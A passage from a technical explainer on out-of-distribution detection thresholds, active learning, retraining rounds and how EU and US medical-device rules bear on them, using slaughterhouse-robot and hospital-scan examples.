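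In *AHA*, Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024) argue for labelling a different region, around the score at which OOD samples become as common as samples of known classes. The detector is least certain there, so labels correct it most often. To find that score, they go through the labelled samples from the lowest score to the highest, adding 1 for each known sample and subtracting 1 for each OOD sample, and look for the highest running total. For example, if seven samples in that order are known, known, OOD, known, known, OOD and OOD, the running totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the most ambiguous score lies between the fifth and sixth samples.

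Counting this way over a whole pool would take too many labels. AHA therefore uses a noisy binary search, which narrows the range of possible scores as labels arrive and allows for a few misleading ones. It then divides the remaining labels equally between the two sides of the score it finds. The test used 500 labels and a pool of 30% ordinary images, 40% noisy ones and 30% textures.

| Region labelled | Ordinary images | Noisy images | Textures | Miss rate | Accuracy on noisy images |
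|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0 | 87 | 413 | 8.47% | 85.44% |
| Around the 95% default | 67 | 263 | 170 | 9.50% | 87.55% |
| AHA | 17 | 219 | 264 | 4.69% | 88.80% |

The highest scores supplied many textures but few noisy images for the classifier to learn from. AHA found plenty of both.

This advantage depends on OOD samples being common. In the running example, with 2% OOD inputs, the two groups become equally frequent only at a score of about 3.48. Only about six inputs a day score higher, four of them OOD. If the operator uses the day's 300 labels around that score, nearly all will go to inputs just below it, and the selection will match the 300 highest-scoring inputs. To label equal numbers on both sides, the operator would have to collect inputs for more than three weeks.

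### Samples the model cannot learn

All these methods assume that a model can learn from the samples it gets. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning on a task where this often fails, answering questions about images. They compared eight selection methods, including k-centre selection, using five models and four collections of about 4,000 to 900,000 questions each. They hid the existing answers, revealed between 5% and 50% of them at the start, and let each method request another 10% at a time, retraining the model after each request.

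The selection methods did little or no better than random choice, and some did worse. Larger starting sets and better uncertainty estimates did not change this.

To find the reason, the researchers trained a model on a whole collection and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question at every pass through the data. For 25 to 30% of the questions, the confidence stayed low throughout. Many of these questions required knowledge from outside the image or reading text in it, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others had several possible answers or needed several steps of reasoning. The models of the time could not learn to answer these questions, however many examples they saw. Because the models remained uncertain about them, the selection methods kept selecting more of them, while random selection picked them only in proportion to their number.

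Karamcheti and colleagues then repeated the comparison after removing the questions with the lowest product of average confidence and variation in confidence. When they removed half the pool, active selection was two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped least.

This supports their explanation but does not show how much of the effect it accounts for. The removal took out half the pool, more than the 25 to 30% that the model could not learn, so it must also have removed other questions. The product is also low for very easy questions, because confidence in their answers hardly varies, and removing those may itself help active selection. On one large collection, training on all the data instead of half raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which left little for any selection method to gain. The removal also required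 the answers to every question, so it can help diagnose the problem, but an operator could not use it to save labels.

Zhan and colleagues cite this result as a reason to keep OOD samples out of the selection, but that remedy suits the problem poorly. Questions about a word on a car belong to the task, and a randomly chosen starting set would contain many of them, so a detector trained on that set would probably classify them as in-distribution. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, measuring again after each round which samples the model can learn and training a second model to recognise the others.

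The later successes are consistent with the negative result, because the labels in the POAL, ALOE and AHA studies were mostly ordinary object classes, which image classifiers can learn from enough examples. In a slaughterhouse, carcasses of an unfamiliar size may need only a few more demonstrations. But if the right cut depends on a bone that the scanner cannot see, the robot will keep making errors after retraining, and an error-based selection rule will keep sending similar carcasses to the workers.

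An operator can look for such groups by tracking the model's error on each kind of added sample. If a group's error stays high while other groups improve, the operator should first check whether its labels are wrong or inconsistent. If the labels are correct, adding more will not help, and the system should keep flagging these samples. The existing labels are still worth keeping, because a model with a better sensor may be able to use them.

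The operator can also test the selection rule by training one copy of the model on the selected samples and another on the same number of samples chosen at random from all inputs. If the first copy performs no better on a random test set that includes the new conditions, the rule isn't worth its complexity.

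## Retraining on the new samples and resetting the threshold

Once reviewers have labelled the selected samples, the team can retrain the model on them. The retrained model makes different errors and usually produces different unfamiliarity scores, so the team also has to reset the threshold. One full cycle of flagging, labelling, retraining and resetting the threshold is an *expansion round*.

### One expansion round

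1. Label the selected flagged inputs and a random sample of all other inputs.
2. Divide the new labels between the training set and the calibration set.
3. Retrain the model on the old and new training data together.
4. Compare the old and new models on held-out old cases and held-out new cases.
5. Recompute the unfamiliarity score of every calibration input and the model's error on it.
6. Set the threshold from these new scores and errors.
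7. Release the new model with its new threshold, or go back to the old pair.

The division in step 2 should be random, but similar samples, such as the 50 large carcasses from one farm, should stay together. Otherwise the robot may do well on the calibration samples only because it trained on near-copies of them, as happened with random folds on clustered map data.

Some retraining rounds make the model worse. Trittenbach, Englhardt and Böhm (2018), in *An Overview and a Benchmark of Active Learning for Outlier Detection*, compared methods that learn from feedback on unusual data, using around 84,000 combinations of settings and simulated labellers. They point out that feedback can temporarily bias a classifier, so quality does not rise steadily. A team should therefore store each model with its threshold and training set, so that it can restore all three. The labels from a failed round are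 still valid and can go into the next one.

### Why the old threshold no longer fits

Adding training samples can change nearest-neighbour distances even if the features stay the same. In the earlier selection example, the training samples filled the range from 0 to 10, the threshold was 1.5, and the team added one very large carcass at 13.5. This reduces the distance from a carcass at 14.9 to its nearest training sample from 4.9 to 1.4, so the old threshold would accept it because of a single demonstration. That threshold was based on error rates for scans near a well-covered range, and errors may be much more common near one isolated sample.

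If the detector measures distances between the model's internal features, retraining also changes those distances. Suppose retraining doubles all the distances in the slaughterhouse example but leaves the cuts as accurate as before. A threshold of 1.5 then flags every scan that used to be more than 0.75 away, which is about 450 of the 1,000 calibration scans instead of 140. If retraining halves the distances instead, the same threshold flags none of the scans, and the robot makes 56 bad cuts instead of 15.

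Retraining usually changes the scores of some groups of inputs more than others. Keeping the threshold at the same percentile would correct for a uniform change of scale, but here it preserves only the flag rate, not the error rate. A separate detector, such as the autoencoder in Philipsen and Moeslund's experiment, can keep its features when the robot's model changes, but the model's errors at each distance still change, so the old error-distance table is out of date.

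Recomputing the table takes computing time but few new labels. The correct cut for a calibration scan doesn't depend on the model, so the team can run the new model on the old calibration set. A threshold based on a labelling budget needs only the new scores.

### Labels from flagged inputs only

Flagged inputs are not representative of what a system receives. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) analyses the bias that results when a team estimates a model's average loss from inputs chosen for being unusual or informative. In its tests on images of handwritten digits, the estimates were too high because the selection favoured hard images. It also reviews 15 highly cited papers on active learning with neural networks, of which two mention the bias and none correct it.

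Suppose the model in the running example misjudges half of all OOD inputs and makes no other errors. Its error rate is then 1% on the whole stream but 9.5% on the 300 highest-scoring inputs, because 57 of those are OOD. A team that used the labels from those 300 inputs to estimate the model's overall error rate would overestimate it almost tenfold.

Farquhar and colleagues correct the estimate with weights. Let N be the number of inputs in the pool, M the number of labels, and q the probability that the selection rule picks this input as its m-th choice. The weight of its loss is

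v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1 ].

Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. An input twice as likely to be chosen as under random selection gets a weight of about one half, as long as M is small compared with N. This weighting uses the same idea as the random audit, but also adjusts for each selected input leaving the pool.

The weights remove the bias only if every input has some chance of being selected. If reviewers see only flagged inputs, the corrected estimate leaves out all errors on accepted inputs. In the example, the estimate would be 0.29%, less than a third of the true rate, so the team would now think the model is much better than it is.

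The random audit fixes this, but it uses labels that could have gone to unfamiliar inputs. If the operator in the running example moves 100 of the 300 daily reviews to the audit, reviewers find about 45 OOD inputs a day among the highest scores instead of 57. The training set gains about a fifth fewer new samples, but the audit provides an estimate that covers the whole stream.

Using the same weights in training improved a linear regression, but made little difference to neural networks or made them slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the neural network result to two biases that partly cancel. A neural network fits its training data better than new data, which makes its training loss too low, while the selection of hard samples makes the loss too high. The weights remove only the second bias. A team that retrains a neural network can therefore usually leave the new samples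 unweighted in training, but it should weight them when it estimates the error rate.

### Labels for training and labels for the threshold

The weights cannot make training samples suitable for testing a threshold. Suppose the slaughterhouse team trains the robot on the 140 calibration scans with distances above 1.5, then reuses all 1,000 scans to set the new threshold. The 140 scans are now training samples, so their distance is 0, and the robot has learnt their cuts. If it gets them all right, only the 15 bad cuts at short distances remain. The manager's 5% limit then seems to hold everywhere, but the calibration set no longer contains any distant scans to test it on.

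The simplest remedy is to keep the training and calibration sets separate, but then labels used for calibration can't be used for training. Cross-validation, which Meyer and Pebesma use for maps, lets each label serve both purposes. However, it multiplies the training time, and the team releases a model that isn't identical to any it tested.

A guarantee that covers repeated rounds needs more labels in each round. To keep the chance that the guarantee fails in any of ten rounds below 5%, the team can allow each round a 0.5% chance of failure, just as Geifman and El-Yaniv divide the allowed chance between thresholds. Supporting a 5% error limit then takes 104 freshly labelled samples with no errors among them in each round, instead of 59.

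*How to Allocate your Label Budget?* (Perini, Giannuzzi and Davis, 2023) proposes BALLAD, a method for deciding whether each batch of labels should go to training an anomaly detector or to setting its rejection threshold. The detector classifies inputs as normal or anomalous and rejects those it is unsure about. The rejected inputs lie near the boundary between the two classes, so they are not simply the most unfamiliar ones. Training benefits from labels near that boundary, but setting the threshold requires labels for randomly chosen inputs, because strategically chosen ones bias the estimate of the detector's performance.

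BALLAD starts by spending one batch on each purpose. In every later round, it gives the next batch to the purpose whose last batch had the higher reward. The default reward is the average change in entropy,

reward = average of |H(p_new) − H(p_old)|, where H(p) = −p log₂ p.

In training, p is the probability that an input is an anomaly, and in setting the threshold, it is the probability that the detector rejects the input. The cosine reward is an alternative that converts these probabilities to yes-or-no decisions and measures how much the list of decisions changed.

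Both rewards measure change in either direction, so a batch that made the detector worse would get the same reward as one that improved it by the same amount. The printed entropy formula also misses some changes. H is 0.5 at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.25, so an input that moves from one to the other contributes nothing.

The researchers tested BALLAD on 18 datasets with between 160 and 48,113 examples, 0.2 to 10% of them anomalies. They ran 15 rounds, each with labels for 2% of the training set, and repeated everything ten times. The penalty was 1 for a wrong prediction and equal to the dataset's share of anomalies for a rejection.

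BALLAD's average cost was 0.043, compared with 0.055 when every label was used for training and 0.054 when every label was used to set the threshold. Of the 16 datasets the paper discusses individually, BALLAD was clearly better on eight. Training alone did about as well or better on five, where the detector was already good, and setting the threshold alone did better on three. On those three, the detector's average AUROC was only 0.57, so it had learnt almost nothing from its labels. When training does not improve a model, a team can still use its labels to decide when to distrust the model's predictions.

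The comparison somewhat favours BALLAD. The training-only strategy set its rejection threshold with the biased training labels, which is the mistake BALLAD is meant to avoid. The baselines also did not include a fixed half-and-half split, an obvious competitor.

The best choice also depends on the penalties for false alarms and missed anomalies. When the penalty for a false alarm was ten times as large as before, BALLAD had the lowest total penalty only while labels covered less than 15% of the training set. Beyond that, using all the labels to set the threshold gave a total penalty about 20% lower than BALLAD's, because the detector raised many false alarms and could avoid them by rejecting those inputs. When the penalty for a missed anomaly was ten times as large, BALLAD's total penalty was 20 to 24% lower than that of the other strategies.

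| Labels, as a share of the training set | Average cost with entropy reward | Average cost with cosine reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0536 | 0.0399 |
| 10% | 0.0420 | 0.0411 |
| 18% | 0.0403 | 0.0457 |
| 30% | 0.0418 | 0.0427 |

The cosine reward led to training in 93% of rounds and the entropy reward in 63%. With the cosine reward, the cost was about as low after the first 2% of labels as at any later budget. The differences are small compared with the variation between datasets, but neither column gives evidence that labelling beyond 18% was worthwhile.

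### Damage to old cases

A neural network uses the same parameters for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so training it on large carcasses can change its cuts on ordinary ones. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on new data destroys much of what a network had learnt. The risk is greatest when a team continues training the model on the new samples alone.

*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews remedies in machine-learned models of the forces between atoms. One is *replay*, which mixes old samples into the new training data. Karimitari and colleagues adapted a large pretrained model to catalysts by training one output branch on the new data and continuing to train another on 30,000 configurations from an older collection. Radova and colleagues instead fixed the lower layers of a network and retrained the rest.

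Replay needs no new labels if the team has kept the old data, but checking that it worked requires some. The team can run the old and new models on the same recent inputs and have reviewers label only those on which the two disagree, since inputs on which they agree don't affect the difference between the error rates.

Suppose the models disagree on 150 of a day's 10,000 inputs. Reviewers find that the old model was right on 90 of these, the new one on 40, and neither on 20. The new model makes 50 more errors, so its error rate is 0.5 percentage points higher. The team should also compare the models separately for each important group, because a large gain in accuracy on grainy scans could hide a loss on one disease.

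### Two thresholds in simulations of atoms

Researchers who simulate atoms have published detailed accounts of whole expansion loops. At each tiny time step, a simulation computes the force on every atom and moves the atoms accordingly. Quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), provide accurate forces but are slow. A model trained on DFT results is much faster, but it can fail on an arrangement of atoms (a configuration) that is unlike its training data. The loop therefore sends unfamiliar configurations to DFT, which replaces the human reviewer.

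Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues (2020), in *The MLIP package*, describe such a loop for moment tensor potentials, a family of these models. In the simplest version, the predicted energy of a new configuration can be a weighted sum of the known energies of m selected training configurations,

E = c₁E₁ + c₂E₂ + … + c_mE_m.

The unfamiliarity score, called the extrapolation grade γ, is the largest absolute value among the weights. The model interpolates when γ is at most 1 and extrapolates when it is higher. When γ is 3, the prediction multiplies one known energy, and any error in it, by three.

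*DP-GEN* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a different score. It trains several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points, and the score is the largest spread in their predictions of the force on any atom. Both programs use two thresholds.

| | Moment tensor potentials | DP-GEN, copper example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Grade of about 2 | Disagreement of 0.05 eV/Å |
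| Upper threshold | Grade of about 10 | Disagreement of 0.20 eV/Å |
| Below both | Simulation continues | No label needed |
| Between them | Candidate for DFT, simulation continues | Candidate for DFT |
| Above both | Simulation stops for retraining | Software discards the configuration |

Novikov and colleagues found that lower thresholds from 1.1 to 5 and upper thresholds from 3 to 20 worked for every material tried so far, though they advise users to run their own tests. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes the same two settings in the newer MLIP-3 software. MLIP-3 can also grade each atom's surroundings separately, which makes it more sensitive to local problems.

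In one run on aluminium, Novikov and colleagues set the thresholds to 3 and 10 and started from ten labelled configurations. In the second round, the simulation ran for four steps before it crossed the upper threshold. The software added the selected configurations to the training set, retrained the model and restarted the simulation from the beginning, because changing the model partway through can violate the conservation of energy. In the 58th round, the simulation completed all 10,000 steps without selecting any configurations. By then, the loop had added 225.

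During those rounds, the error on a separate validation set fell only from 13.5% to 12%, while the share of the simulation completed rose from 0 to 100%. The researchers attribute most of the remaining error to noise from their low-compute DFT settings. A team tracking only the average error might have stopped after the first round, with a model that failed within a few steps.

The lower threshold strongly affects the number of labels. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test by Podryabinkin and Shapeev in which raising one threshold from 1 to 11 reduced the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error stayed at about 0.015 eV/Å, but the largest error rose at the highest setting. In a simulation of lithium, choosing configurations by their grade prevented every failure with about 50 extra calculations, whereas adding one at regular intervals took 1,500 and only postponed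 the failures.

DP-GEN's copper model took 48 rounds. The software explored 25 million configurations and labelled 7,646 of them, or 0.03%. It chooses configurations to label at random from the middle band, with at most 300 per round for each bulk crystal structure. It records every step, so users can return to an earlier one and change the settings. Other materials needed more labels. *Origin of negative thermal expansion and pressure induced amorphization in zirconium tungstate* (2022) reports 56 rounds and 20,460 configurations. *Accurate Deep Potential model for the Al-Cu-Mg alloy* (2020) reports that a poor first model also makes later rounds need more computation.

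Discarding the most unfamiliar inputs makes sense here because the model's own mistakes produce many of them. For example, a poor model may push two atoms impossibly close together, which a better model would never do. *Deep Learning of Accurate Force Field of Ferroelectric HfO2* (2020) adds that DFT may fail to give a usable answer for such inputs. A hospital cannot discard its most unfamiliar scans in this way, because they come from real patients.

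### Matching the thresholds to errors

Both programs keep the same numerical thresholds from round to round. They can do this because they recompute the score after each retraining, and its scale has a fixed meaning. Extrapolation always begins at a grade of 1, and DP-GEN measures disagreement in units of force. Fixed thresholds work only if the same score still corresponds to roughly the same error after retraining. Otherwise they need to be reset.

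*Deep Potentials for Materials Science* (2022) calls disagreement between networks a good indicator of error, but Chepkasov and colleagues cite several recent comparisons in which the relationship was weak and unreliable. They consider calibration on unlabelled configurations largely unsolved. The more recent evidence is the better guide, since networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

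In *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) calibrate the score on held-out DFT results. The standard method divides the true force error on each atom by the model's estimated uncertainty, takes a high quantile of these ratios, and multiplies all future uncertainties by that quantile. A single factor fails when the ratio varies. If the ratio is 2 for atoms inside a crystal and 10 for atoms at its surface, a factor of 4 makes the uncertainty too large inside and too small at the surface.

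Ho and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the factor from each atom's surroundings. In tests with the general-purpose model MACE-MP-0, they report that the calibrated uncertainties follow the true errors far more closely. However, their method loses the formal guarantee of the standard one. The network also uses the model's internal features, so it would need retraining whenever those features change. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) applies a related calibration to forces and to properties of silicon.

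Atomic simulation is well suited to expanding the training set, even when calibration is imperfect. DFT can label any configuration the team chooses, and each calculation gives the forces on all atoms. It also avoids the errors human reviewers make when they are tired or a case is rare. Stopping a simulation harms nobody, and the team can restart it. DFT has errors compared with experiments, and some calculations fail, but the failures are usually easy to detect and exclude. A team that relies on human reviewers will probably need more checks and have a slower loop.

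### New photographs at Zalando

The online fashion shop Zalando has used human labels to reset a threshold without first retraining the model. O'Grady explains in *Tuning Image Classifiers using Human-In-The-Loop* that the shop's classifiers find products with attributes such as a leopard print so that customers can search for them. A new style of photography can make the images differ from the training data. Labelling all roughly 600,000 products would cost too much, and there may be no labelled pictures in the new style for retraining.

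The threshold here is on the classifier's confidence that a product has the attribute, and products above it get the search label. The method, AutoThreshold, works as follows:

1. Sort the images by confidence and start with the threshold at the maximum.
2. Have people label a group of images around the current threshold.
3. Move the threshold to the value that gives the best balance of precision and recall on the labels so far. Precision is the share of selected products that have the attribute, and recall is the share of products with the attribute that the classifier selects.
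4. Repeat until the threshold stops moving.

O'Grady reports very good convergence but gives no error rates. The labelled products all come from around the successive thresholds, so they never include a leopard-print dress that the classifier scores very low. The method's estimate of recall is therefore probably too high. Labelling a random sample of the remaining products would correct this, though missing a search label matters much less than missing a disease.

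The new labels can also help train the next classifier. If Zalando uses them that way, it will need other labels to set the new classifier's threshold.

The driving and medical studies described earlier also cover only part of an expansion round. Taylor and colleagues set new thresholds for different weather, and Ye and colleagues used labels on medical images to adjust the scores of later ones. Neither result shows how far a threshold moves when a team adds the labelled images to the training set and retrains, so a team in either field should measure this in its first round.

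### When to stop

In atomic simulations, the usual signal to stop retraining is a falling flag rate. DP-GEN stopped when every new configuration fell below the lower threshold in the work on hafnium oxide, and when almost every one did in the work on aluminium alloys. The rate can fall quickly. *Deep Potential generation scheme and simulation protocol for the Li10GeP2S12-type superionic conductors* (2020) reports that 300 labels were enough for most low-temperature configurations to count as accurate in the next round, although the whole project used about 4,000 labels.

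If the threshold is set from a labelling budget, the flag rate can't show progress, because the quantile rule flags 3% of inputs however good the model becomes. The flag rate can also fall because the detector has become worse, or because the team kept an old threshold after the distances shrank. A fall counts as progress only if the random audit shows that the error rate among accepted inputs has not risen.

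Another signal is that the error rate measured by the audit stops improving. But a small audit won't show a clear improvement even if there is one. To distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.8% with reasonable confidence, a team needs about 18,000 random labels for each model, which takes almost a year per model at 50 labels a day. Labelling only the inputs on which two models disagree is a much faster way to compare them.

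A flat average error can also hide rare failures, as in the aluminium run. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study by Kang and colleagues of models for 112 materials. The test errors were very small, but for about 9% of the materials the models got rare events seriously wrong, such as a defect that should have formed and did not. The researchers worked on two of these failures and corrected both with about 300 extra calculations on uncertain but physically plausible configurations. Where rare failures matter, the team should stop only when the error is also flat in the groups where such failures would occur.

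When a system's errors cost money, the team can compare the cost of a round with what it saves. Suppose the slaughterhouse handles 1,000 carcasses a day with the accountant's threshold of 2.0. As before, a manual cut costs €6 and a bad cut costs €20. Each round costs €2,000 for extra demonstrations, retraining and tests.

| After round | Carcasses flagged a day | Bad cuts a day | Additional saving a day | Days to recover the cost |
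|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 33 | – | – |
| 1 | 30 | 28 | €220 | 9 |
| 2 | 25 | 27 | €50 | 40 |
| 3 | 24 | 27 | €6 | 333 |

If customers change their specifications every 60 days, the first two rounds save more than they cost, but the third does not. The team knows how much a round saves only after completing it, so it has to predict the next round's saving from the last. A new supplier with unusual carcasses can make another round worthwhile. If the tolerance is a safety limit, the system has to meet it whatever a round costs, if necessary by flagging more inputs. Further rounds then save money mainly by reducing the number of flags.

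The random audit should continue after the last round, to catch changes that the detector cannot see, such as a new cutting specification.

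## Who sets the tolerance and what the rules require

Once a team knows the tolerance, choosing a threshold is a technical task. Two engineers with the same calibration set and the same limit of 5% bad cuts should arrive at nearly the same threshold. But they cannot calculate from the scans whether 5% is acceptable. The slaughterhouse company that chooses the limit also pays for most of the spoiled meat, whereas at the hospital, patients who did not choose the limit suffer the consequences of misses.

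### Who decides what others must bear

The developer knows the detector best, but not how many unfamiliar scans a particular hospital will receive. It also has a commercial interest in a loose threshold, which makes its product cheaper to run. The hospital knows its scans and staff, but a loose threshold saves it reviewing time and puts the risk on its patients. A regulator has neither interest, but it cannot examine every site.

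Patients have the strongest claim to help set the tolerance, since they are the ones harmed by errors. Excessive caution also harms them, because every false flag can delay a diagnosis, so they would not necessarily choose the strictest limit. In practice they have little influence on any particular threshold. Under both the EU and the US rules described below, the developer proposes the limit, and an outside body may check it.

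### Fixed limits and limits argued for each system

A regulator could set one limit for all developers, such as a miss rate of at most 5% for every diagnostic classifier. An inspector could check compliance without following a long argument, and no developer could gain an advantage by accepting more misses than its competitors.

But the same miss rate means more harm at a hospital that receives more OOD scans. A developer could also meet a fixed limit by choosing favourable test images, because a detector's miss rate at one threshold can vary widely between sets of images, as ODIN's did. The regulator would have to specify the test images too, and update them as new scanners and diseases appeared.

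A limit argued for each system can take local conditions into account, but the developer usually writes the argument. The European Commission's original approach would have required developers to judge "any" remaining risk acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024) considered this unworkable in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. They wanted these judgements to allow for reasonableness, costs and benefits, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people concerned. A reasonableness test lets a developer argue that 37,000 reviews are too many to prevent one harm. It also lets the developer argue against any limit it finds expensive, so regulatory guidance and outside involvement are important.

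Regulators could combine the two approaches by setting the tolerable level of harm for each kind of use and requiring developers to show what miss rate that level implies at each site. Aviation engineers already work roughly this way.

### The safety case

A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It is the most widely used way to show that a system is safe enough, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York. Engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole system, analyse how each component could contribute to a hazard, and set requirements for each component.

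The next table does this for the running example with the better detector, whose OOD scores have a mean of 4. The reviewers' figure is invented.

| Level | Requirement | What the argument has to support |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | At most one harm in 20 days from OOD scans | This amount of harm is acceptable |
| Detector and reviewers together | Miss at most 5% of OOD scans | The hospital receives 200 a day, and the estimates of misjudgements and harm are right |
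| Reviewers | Overlook at most 2% of the OOD scans they receive | Reviewers achieve this under normal workload |
| Detector | Miss at most about 3.1% of OOD scans | The calibration set resembles the scans in use |
| Threshold | 2.13 | The scores have not changed since calibration |

The detector's miss rate must be below 5% because the reviewers' mistakes count toward the same limit. A threshold for a 5% miss rate would need 281 reviews a day, but the stricter threshold needs about 357, more than the 300 available. The hospital would discover this shortfall before buying the system if someone wrote down the requirements first.

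Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers define measurable requirements for OOD detection at the specification stage, before training a model. Their example is a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, instead of "a robust OOD detector". Elsewhere they count OOD inputs as positive, so X would be the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged and Y the share of OOD inputs caught. They give no values for X and Y, and no single pair would suit every system.

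The requirement must also state which inputs it covers. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector built for Europe as an example. A Chinese sign lies outside its *operational design domain*, the conditions for which its developers intended it. A rare European sign lies inside that domain, but the training set may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how it was trained. An out-of-distribution detector that flags every Chinese sign could still miss the rare European ones, even though the developers promise in the safety case that the car will handle them.

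In their review, Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a good error rate as proof of safety. A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%. Too many false flags slow a system down and make its operators distrust it. The review also cites Ramakrishna's observation that the usual safety-case templates do not capture how the evidence for a machine-learning component affects the argument for the whole system. In the table, that is the step from the detector's miss rate to harm, which depends on the least certain estimates.

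The argument must still hold after release, even if OOD scans become more common. When monitoring shows a lasting shift in the data, Hodge and colleagues say the team should return to the specification stage and update the operational domain and the safety case as well as the model.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, but gives no figure for acceptable risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) makes this judgement as part of its risk management. It must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, for example with an OOD threshold and a safe fallback.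 It must also give the deployer (the organisation using the system) information and, where appropriate, training.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider cannot prevent a shortage of reviewers at a hospital, but it can tell the hospital how many reviews a threshold is likely to require.

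Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use, but it does not set a minimum accuracy. The choice of metric therefore matters. With the 95% default in the original running example, the detector misses 60% of the OOD inputs. If the model gets all of these wrong but makes no other errors, it is still right on about 98.7% of the inputs it accepts. A provider could truthfully declare that accuracy, although the hospital needs to know the miss rate.

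Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a limit on how many cases one person may review in a day.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops). If a team trains a tumour classifier on its own answers, an Alzheimer's scan that the detector missed can become a training example of a healthy brain. The team can avoid this by training only on human labels.

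A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at that assessment. A provider could therefore describe its expansion rounds in advance, including how it will reset the threshold and what miss rate each new version must achieve. A system that engineers retrain between releases may not count as continuing to learn, but the general definition also excludes planned changes, so the result is probably the same.

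### Later dates and moving boundaries

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples. The regulation postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices.

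A system already on the market by the relevant date remains exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider may therefore put off retraining to keep the exemption, even if retraining would make the system safer. It is debatable whether retraining the model or changing the threshold counts as a significant design change.

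The requirements for hospitals could also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply in full. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I. The Act's main requirements do not apply directly to products in that section. The Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, still treats medical devices as part of Section A.

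The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. If the slaughterhouse robot is high-risk, its AI requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation, through rules due to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether it is high-risk depends partly on whether its AI is a safety component, meaning that it has a safety function or that its failure endangers people or property. Software that only improves efficiency or checks quality has no safety function, so it can qualify only in the second way. The manager's 2 cm limit mainly concerns meat quality. The engineer's 3 cm limit is meant to stop blades breaking on bones, so a detector that enforces it is more likely to qualify.

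### Retraining within an approved plan in the US

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Each retraining of a diagnostic model may count as such a change. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer can have specific changes approved in advance and then make them without a new application.

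The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the current version (2025), which has the same title, keeps this structure. The last column gives an invented example for the brain-scan classifier.

| Part | Purpose | Brain-scan classifier |
|---|---|---|
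| Description of modifications | States the planned changes | Retrain on grainy scans from new scanners, up to ten times, and reset the threshold each time |
| Modification protocol | Gives the methods, tests and acceptance criteria | Release a version only if it flags all of 104 newly confirmed OOD scans |
| Impact assessment | Weighs benefits and risks and explains how to reduce the risks | Compare old and new versions on stored scans to find any new errors |

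The figure of 104 supports 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% in all ten rounds, provided the scans are a random sample of the OOD scans encountered in use.

A plan should contain a "limited number" of specific changes, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), so it does not permit open-ended retraining. The manufacturer must follow the plan exactly and make a new submission if it deviates, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025). Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans in all three of its main routes to market, and that changes must stay within the device's intended use. Retraining a tumour classifier to diagnose Alzheimer's disease would probably fall outside that use.

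The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, and the FDA reviews them along with the rest of the application. The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the data used for training and tuning, and generally come from different sites. A calibration set used to choose the threshold would probably count as tuning data, so the manufacturer would need another set to show that the threshold works.

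US law also limits the gradual loosening of thresholds from one product to the next. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore cannot use a threshold loosened in a later version as the basis for comparison.

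### Aviation and the missing numbers

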